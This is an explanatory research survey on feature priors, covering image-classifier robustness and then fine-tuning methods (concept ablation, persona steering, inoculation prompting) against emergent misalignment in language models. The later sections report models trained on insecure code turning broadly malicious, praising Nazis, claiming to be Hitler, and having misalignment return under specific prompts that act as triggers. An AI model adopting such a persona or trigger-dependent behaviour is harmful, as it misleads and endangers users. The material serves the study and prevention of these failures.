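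STAR reduced mean corruption error from 79.2 for standard training to 57.4. A control with three identical classifiers, all trained with both kinds of change, reached 60.7, so most of the improvement comes from the augmentation and only about three points from specialisation. This is still evidence that a fixed preference lowers accuracy somewhat. Training on stylised images did better than STAR on sketches (43.4% against 38.3%), as expected when a shift removes nearly all texture.

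### Effective robustness

In Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 with average accuracy on the other tests, leaving out attacks and stylised images. Effective robustness, introduced in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separates robustness to a shift from this general advantage of better classifiers:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(in-distribution accuracy),

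where β gives the accuracy under shift that standard networks with the same in-distribution accuracy usually reach.

Recht and colleagues found a line for ImageNet-V2 on which accuracy equals 1.11 times ImageNet accuracy minus 20.2 points. A standard network with 76% accuracy on ImageNet should therefore reach about 64.2% on ImageNet-V2. If an intervention lowers the network's accuracy to 72% on ImageNet and 62% on ImageNet-V2, it makes more errors on both datasets. Its effective robustness is nevertheless +2.3 points, because the line predicts only 59.7% for a network with 72% on ImageNet. A larger network with 80% on ImageNet and 68.6% on ImageNet-V2 is more accurate on both, but its effective robustness is zero because it lies exactly on the line.

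Taori, Dave and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift that an intervention produces. In the example, this is 62 − 64.2 = −2.2 points. A useful intervention should raise both effective and relative robustness. In practice, they fit β after rescaling the accuracies with the function ln(p/(1 − p)), because the relationship between the accuracies curves near 0% and 100%.

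### Damaged images and newly collected photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. These included 78 networks with standard training, 86 with an intervention meant to improve robustness and 30 trained on much more data. Several interventions gave substantial effective robustness to artificial corruptions or attacks, but this hardly carried over to ImageNet-V2. Among the networks without standard training, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of 0.24 with accuracy on corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks.

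The line fitted to in-distribution accuracy accounted for nearly 100% of the variation in accuracy among standard networks on ImageNet-V2, and for 95% on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions. Among the most accurate networks, the main exceptions had trained on much more data, and even their advantage was small. One trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points. More data didn't always help, since a network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection scored −0.2.

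Adversarially trained networks did show effective robustness on two video datasets, averaging 6.7 and 4.9 points. The test requires a network to classify a frame correctly along with all its close neighbours, which look almost the same to a person. This result makes sense because adversarial training penalises sensitivity to small changes like those between neighbouring frames. But relative robustness was negative for the ResNet-50s, at −8.5 and −0.7 points. They made more errors than networks without adversarial training because they were less accurate to begin with.

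These results are evidence against the claim that feature priors improve robustness to distribution shifts in general, but not against the narrower version of the popular account, which doesn't predict a gain on ImageNet-V2.

### Renditions and real blur

Hendrycks and colleagues disagreed with the conclusion that artificial augmentation doesn't help with natural shifts. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix cut a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs of the same classes stayed at about 8%. In-distribution accuracy can't explain a gain this large. Taori and colleagues analysed the same networks and calculated an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

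Hendrycks and colleagues didn't measure texture use in this experiment, but Gavrikov and Keuper measured shape bias in networks trained with the same augmentations. Shape bias was 0.21 with standard training, 0.30 with AugMix, 0.39 with DeepAugment and 0.52 with both. Accuracy on ImageNet-R rose in the same order, as the popular account predicts. But low-frequency bias also rose in that order, from 0.63 to 0.84, as did high-frequency bias, from 0.01 to 0.09. These results therefore don't show which of these changes improved accuracy, or whether more varied training images caused all of them.

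Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 photographs that were blurry when taken. Every type of intervention that helped with the artificial corruptions of ImageNet-C also helped with these photographs. How a shift changes the image seems to matter more than whether the shift is artificial.

Results on other shifts support this view. Stylisation raised the error rate on shopfronts in France from 56.7% to 59.3%, and raised it by almost the same amount on North American shopfronts. On clothing photographs with changes in size, viewpoint, zoom or how much of an item was hidden, stylisation raised the average score from 55.1 to 57.1. But it also raised the score on photographs like those in training, from 77.6 to 80.2, so general improvement could account for the whole gain.

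### The explanation by training data

CLIP, the network trained on 400 million captioned images, was much more robust to natural shifts than earlier networks. Its accuracy fell by about 6 points from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, compared with 12 for most others. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. CLIP differed from earlier networks in the size and content of its training set, its learning from captions, its use of text prompts to name the classes, and its contrastive loss, which rewards matching each image with its own caption.

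One study tested the effect of captions by recovering the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. It trained one network on the images with this text and another on the same images with class labels. Both networks had about the same effective robustness as other ImageNet networks, far below CLIP's. Training with captions therefore added no robustness when the images were the same.

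They then trained a network on YFCC-15M, a broad set of about 15 million Flickr images, with nearly all the language removed. The network first learned from the images alone, by matching altered versions of the same picture, and then trained as an ordinary classifier on 1.7 million of them, labeled by searching the captions for class names. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP network trained on all the images and captions. The two had similar effective robustness, and both had more than networks trained on ImageNet.

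Other experiments made the remaining causes unlikely. Changing the prompts improved effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, and contrastive losses gave little or no benefit on ImageNet images. Taori and colleagues had found that shrinking the training set to as little as 1/32 of ImageNet lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Fang and colleagues conclude that the more diverse training distribution is the main cause.

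We can't tell from this which property of the images matters. The gains on drawings may come from training on images that resemble them. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining on a billion images from Instagram, which has plenty of artwork, cut a large network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on a larger version of ImageNet, with ten times as many labelled images, cut the error only from 63.9% to 62.8%. But resemblance to drawings can't explain CLIP's advantage on ImageNet-V2, which consists of ordinary photographs.

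Broad data might also improve robustness by changing which features a network uses. If a dataset includes real, cartoon and toy cats, fur predicts the label less reliably, much as it does after stylisation. This is consistent with Burgert and colleagues' removal tests, in which disrupting local shape hurt CLIP much less than a standard ResNet-50. But Gavrikov and Keuper found that a ResNet-50 trained with 100 million additional images had the same shape bias as the standard network (0.21), although it generally performed better.

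It is less clear whether large, varied datasets make explicit feature priors unnecessary. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix was more robust on ImageNet-C than a network pretrained on about 1,000 times as much labelled data, but training sets have changed a great deal since then. Fang and colleagues compared training sets without adding a feature prior to the broader one, so their experiments don't settle the question either. A direct test would train networks on the same broad dataset with and without such a prior.

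### What correlations can and can't rule out

A shape bias of about 0.5 doesn't guarantee robustness to corruption, since an adversarially trained network with that shape bias does worse on ImageNet-C than the standard network. Raising shape bias isn't necessary for an improvement either, because the network trained with the modern recipe improves without it.

A weak or negative correlation doesn't show that a preference has no effect, because another difference between the networks may cancel or outweigh it. Suppose accuracy on damaged images is 40 + 20b − 40d, where b is shape bias and d is the share of useful detail that a network ignores. A standard network with b = 0.2 and d = 0 scores 44. Strong adversarial training raises b to 0.7 but also raises d to 0.5, so the network scores 40 + 14 − 20 = 34. In this invented example, the network with more shape bias is less accurate, even though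 shape bias itself always improves accuracy. The adversarially trained networks in Gavrikov and Keuper's study could follow this pattern. They differ only in the attack used in training, so any side effect of stronger attacks would increase along with shape bias.

A positive correlation across models also doesn't show that training for one kind of robustness will improve another. Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on images with altered brightness or added Gaussian blur was among the better predictors of accuracy on new photographs. But networks trained on images altered in these ways had no substantial effective robustness on the new photographs.

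Comparisons are more informative when the networks differ in fewer respects. Three of Gavrikov and Keuper's networks trained on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. One learned to predict the shape's label, one the texture's label and one a mixture of both. Their accuracies on ImageNet-C were 47.6%, 41.8% and 48.3%, compared with 41.1% for standard training. All three trained on equally varied images, so variety alone can't explain why the network with texture labels gained so little. Variety seems to help when the label stays with the shape, which teaches the network that changing the texture doesn't change the label. The network with mixed labels did best, although its shape bias was only 0.26, slightly below the 0.28 of the network with shape labels.

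## Removing a concept while fine-tuning a language model

In the image experiments, researchers changed the training pictures or the loss and then had to infer which features the network had stopped using. In a language model, they can choose a feature inside the network and remove it during training without changing the examples. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang et al., 2025) introduced a method for this, called CAFT. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. CAFT aims to let the model learn the task in those examples without also learning an unwanted concept that comes with it.

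### The insecure-code example

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on programming requests answered with insecure code. The users in these examples don't ask for insecure code, and the answers don't warn them about it (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The trained models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

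Betley and colleagues also used two control datasets. One had the same requests with secure answers. The other kept the insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset led to harmful answers on the standard test questions, so insecure code alone doesn't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate request explains the insecure answer without any malicious intent. Malice therefore resembles a misleading cue, because it fits the insecure code in the original training data but leads to harmful answers elsewhere.

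The in-distribution test measures whether the model has learned to write insecure code. The out-of-distribution test uses open-ended questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and another language model grades the answers.

### Finding and removing the directions

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activations, which every layer updates. A concept often corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of activations, so that moving the activations in that direction makes the concept more prominent in the output. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe how CAFT finds and removes such directions:

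1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and compare its activations before and after.
2. Find candidate directions, either with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions in which the differences vary most, or with a sparse autoencoder.
3. Read the passages that activate each candidate most strongly, and select the directions that represent the unwanted concept. A person or another language model can do this.
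4. Fine-tune the original model again, this time removing the selected directions from its activations at certain layers.
5. Use the finished model without the removal.

If h is the list of activations and the columns of Q are the selected directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the removal in step 4 is the projection

h ← h − QQᵀh.

For example, suppose the only selected direction is q = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). The component of h along q is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the projection gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along q.

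The projection also affects the gradients. The later layers receive nothing along q, so the loss doesn't depend on the component in that direction and the gradient with respect to it is zero. Training therefore doesn't directly strengthen the concept at that layer.

The projection is applied only during training because its purpose is to change what the model learns. Keeping it afterwards could remove information the original model may need for other things, such as recognising and refusing malicious requests, since superposition can make one direction carry several concepts. Jain and colleagues' edge maps, by contrast, removed colour both in training and in use. Stopping the projection after training carries a risk, because the new weights were trained without the removed component.

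### Results of removing a concept

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) directly tested the effect of projecting out a group of directions associated with a misaligned persona throughout fine-tuning. With these directions removed, 0.0% of answers were broadly misaligned. Projecting out the same number of random directions at the same layers left the rate at 27.5%, almost the same as with no projection. Adding the persona directions to the original model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers, and adding them more strongly produced more.

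This is stronger causal evidence than most of the image studies provide. The training examples were identical in every condition, so neither their variety nor their resemblance to the test data can explain the difference. The comparison with random directions also makes it unlikely that just any projection of this size would have worked. But the persona directions may carry a larger share of the model's activity than random ones do, and the study did not control for that. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) repeated the operation at two other model sizes with a different fine-tuning method, and misalignment fell at both sizes.

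The result also fits the reweighting explanation. The original model could already produce the misaligned persona, so fine-tuning seems to have made an existing feature more influential instead of creating a new one.

The comparison with images has limits, however. Fog or noise damages an image classifier's features, whereas a question about money leaves a language model's features intact and only makes malice inappropriate. The language experiments are therefore better evidence about misleading cues than about common corruptions. They also measure harmful answers instead of accuracy, and they depend on finding a few directions that represent the concept, which may be harder to do for texture in an image classifier.

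#### Keeping the task while removing the concept

A model can avoid learning malice by learning nothing from fine-tuning, so Riché and colleagues compared methods on nine tasks that each combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one. In one task, the training answers were in French and gave dangerous advice about extreme sports. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French on any subject without becoming harmful.

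On average, CAFT balanced the two traits less well than the best methods. These included preventative steering and inoculation prompting, which supply the unwanted trait during training. The confidence intervals were wide, and results varied considerably between tasks. Riché and colleagues used their own version of CAFT, which took its directions from a model trained only on the unwanted trait. This should make the directions purer, but the comparison doesn't test the original procedure exactly.

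Another alternative to CAFT is to remove directions from the gradients instead of the activations. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested one such method, GRASP, on a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on insecure code. GRASP reduced misalignment to 0.0% on two sets of test questions and kept 98% of the task performance of ordinary fine-tuning. It did better than both versions of CAFT on both measures. In a second experiment, a much smaller model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to 2.7% of general questions. Removing an automatically chosen direction from the activations reduced this to 1.3% without making the model worse at the narrow task.

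GRASP's success is hard to reconcile with the persona study, where projecting the weight gradients instead of the activations had no effect. The choice of directions may explain the disagreement. Projecting the gradients also restricts how the weights change but still lets later layers use the concept, which may also contribute.

#### When training finds another route

Removing some directions may leave others that have the same effect. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tested a related method that constrains selected features of a sparse autoencoder during fine-tuning. The method greatly reduced misalignment after one pass through the training data, but misalignment returned with further training.

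To find out why, the study replaced some of the retrained model's activations with those of the original model. The results indicated that the harmful signal was present at or before the blocked layer, which suggests that the selected features did not cover every direction that could carry it. The two-feature model has the same weakness. If feature B appears in several places and only some copies are replaced, the classifier can still use the rest.

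### Supplying the unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering, from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), does the opposite of CAFT by adding the unwanted direction during fine-tuning. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, explain how to calculate the direction. The model answers a set of questions twice, once with an instruction to be evil and once with an instruction to be helpful. The persona vector v is the difference between the average activations at one layer:

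v = average of h with the evil instruction − average of h with the helpful instruction.

During fine-tuning, the activations at that layer become

h ← h + αv,

where α sets the strength. After training, the model runs without the added vector.

In inoculation prompting, the training examples include an instruction to show the trait. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never spoke Spanish once the instruction was removed, but it still often used capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model still often spoke Spanish but almost never used capitals after the instruction was removed.

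#### Why this can reduce learning

Training changes a model only to the extent that its answers differ from the training answers. Suppose the insecure answers are most probable when the activation along the malice direction is 10, and the original model's activation is 0. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the weights to supply all 10 units. If steering supplies 8, the weights need to supply only 2, and only those 2 remain when the steering stops. If steering supplies 12, the weights learn to subtract 2.

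The same thing can happen in the two-feature model, where ordinary least squares relies mostly on B. If the score already includes exactly B's part of the least-squares solution during training, least squares gives A its usual weight and B no additional weight. Once that part is removed, the classifier uses only A and is 97.7% accurate, whether or not B reverses. Removing B from the training data would give the same accuracy. But if training supplies twice B's part, B gets a negative weight as large as its usual weight, and the final classifier is almost always wrong on unchanged data.

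A feature prior can therefore reduce how much a model learns to use a feature without removing the feature or making it less predictive. It can do this by supplying the feature from outside the weights, which leaves them little to learn. This complicates the popular account that training discourages a feature by making it less useful or harder to detect.

Several controls support this explanation. Tan and colleagues found that instructions describing malice or subtly faulty code reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, but a similar instruction that mentioned neither did not reduce it. They also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. A similar association between a character called Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect.

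Riché and colleagues used an inoculation adapter, a small set of extra weights trained only on the unwanted trait, to supply that trait during fine-tuning. They attached the adapter to the model, kept the adapter's weights fixed while fine-tuning the model on the main task, and then discarded the adapter. In most tasks, the adapter lowered the loss at the start of training, as expected if it already accounted for part of the training answers. An adapter with random weights of the same overall size had almost no effect on what the model learned. But an adapter trained on an unrelated trait reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait, so accounting for the training answers may not be the only mechanism.

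#### An independent comparison

Kaczér and colleagues tested steering and inoculation on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions like those in training. A good method should lower the first percentage but not the second, which measures how well the model learned its narrow task.

| Training data | Question type | Ordinary | Steering | Inoculation |
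|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | General | 4.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| | Like training | 51.6 | 51.3 | 53.2 |
| Bad legal advice | General | 25.3 | 1.0 | 16.5 |
| | Like training | 22.7 | 3.9 | 18.1 |
| Bad medical advice | General | 19.8 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| | Like training | 51.7 | 29.7 | 52.5 |
| Bad security advice | General | 26.3 | 1.8 | 17.9 |
| | Like training | 16.8 | 6.2 | 14.7 |

Steering nearly eliminates harmful answers to general questions, but the model still performs the narrow task only when that task is writing insecure code. This may be because giving harmful advice depends heavily on the evil direction, while writing insecure code depends on it less. As with misleading cues in images, the method has to weaken the unwanted feature more than the wanted one.

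Inoculation works less well here than in Tan and colleagues' experiments, where it almost completely prevented emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1. Kaczér and colleagues found it more effective in a 32-billion-parameter model. Each figure in the table comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

Inoculation prompting also depends on whether the model can follow the instruction. Riché and colleagues tested three traits that prompts could barely produce: an unfamiliar cipher, hate speech that the model refused to write, and flattery in a model without instruction training. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, CAFT did slightly better, and preventative steering worked for two of the three traits.

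### Traits that return with the right prompt

Inoculation may teach a model to show the trait only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model gave few harmful answers without an instruction, but harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought the misalignment back. The same instructions did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

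The control dataset with legitimate requests had a similar problem. GPT-4.1 trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question came with an educational explanation like those in training. GPT-4o showed little of this effect.

In another experiment, the training answers matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the models identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of answers when the question used a particular format from training. Inoculation reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models. But restoring the inoculation instruction made the successfully inoculated models identify themselves as Hitler in nearly 100% of answers. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters triggered the persona in some of them.

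Such triggers were weaker when the model being trained had written the training answers itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, then tested it with the exact inoculation instruction. It gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, and 21.6% if another model had. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

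Inoculation adapters may avoid part of the problem because users can't recreate a discarded adapter by typing a prompt. In three tasks where inoculation prompting created new triggers, Riché and colleagues found none with the basic version of the adapters. They found some when the adapter's strength could vary during training.

### Failures and side effects of steering

Preventative steering can stop a model from learning a harmless task. Kaczér and colleagues trained a small model on maths problems with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training favours those that earn a reward. Accuracy rose from 66.33% to 90.66% with ordinary training and to 91.00% with inoculation prompting, but was 66.00% with weak steering and 38.33% with strong steering. Steering may do more damage in reinforcement learning because it changes the answers that the model learns from.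 In ordinary fine-tuning on a Faroese question-answering task, steering improved the results.

Adding the direction can also affect behaviour it was not meant to change. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on examples of hallucination (invented information) or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They varied the steering strength from 0 to 3 and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

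With the hallucination vector, compliance on one benchmark fell from 72.3% to 4.4% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 61.0% to 22.0% in a Llama model. Yet hallucination remained at 77.3% in the Qwen model and 94.6% in the Llama model. The vector therefore changed refusals much more than the trait it was meant to control. Fine-tuning on the hallucination examples seems to have weakened refusals, so part of the drop in compliance may come from preventing that damage.

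Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In the Llama model, compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one benchmark but fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. Tang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the smaller changes are uncertain. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed in any of the models, so that test alone would not have revealed even the large changes in refusals.
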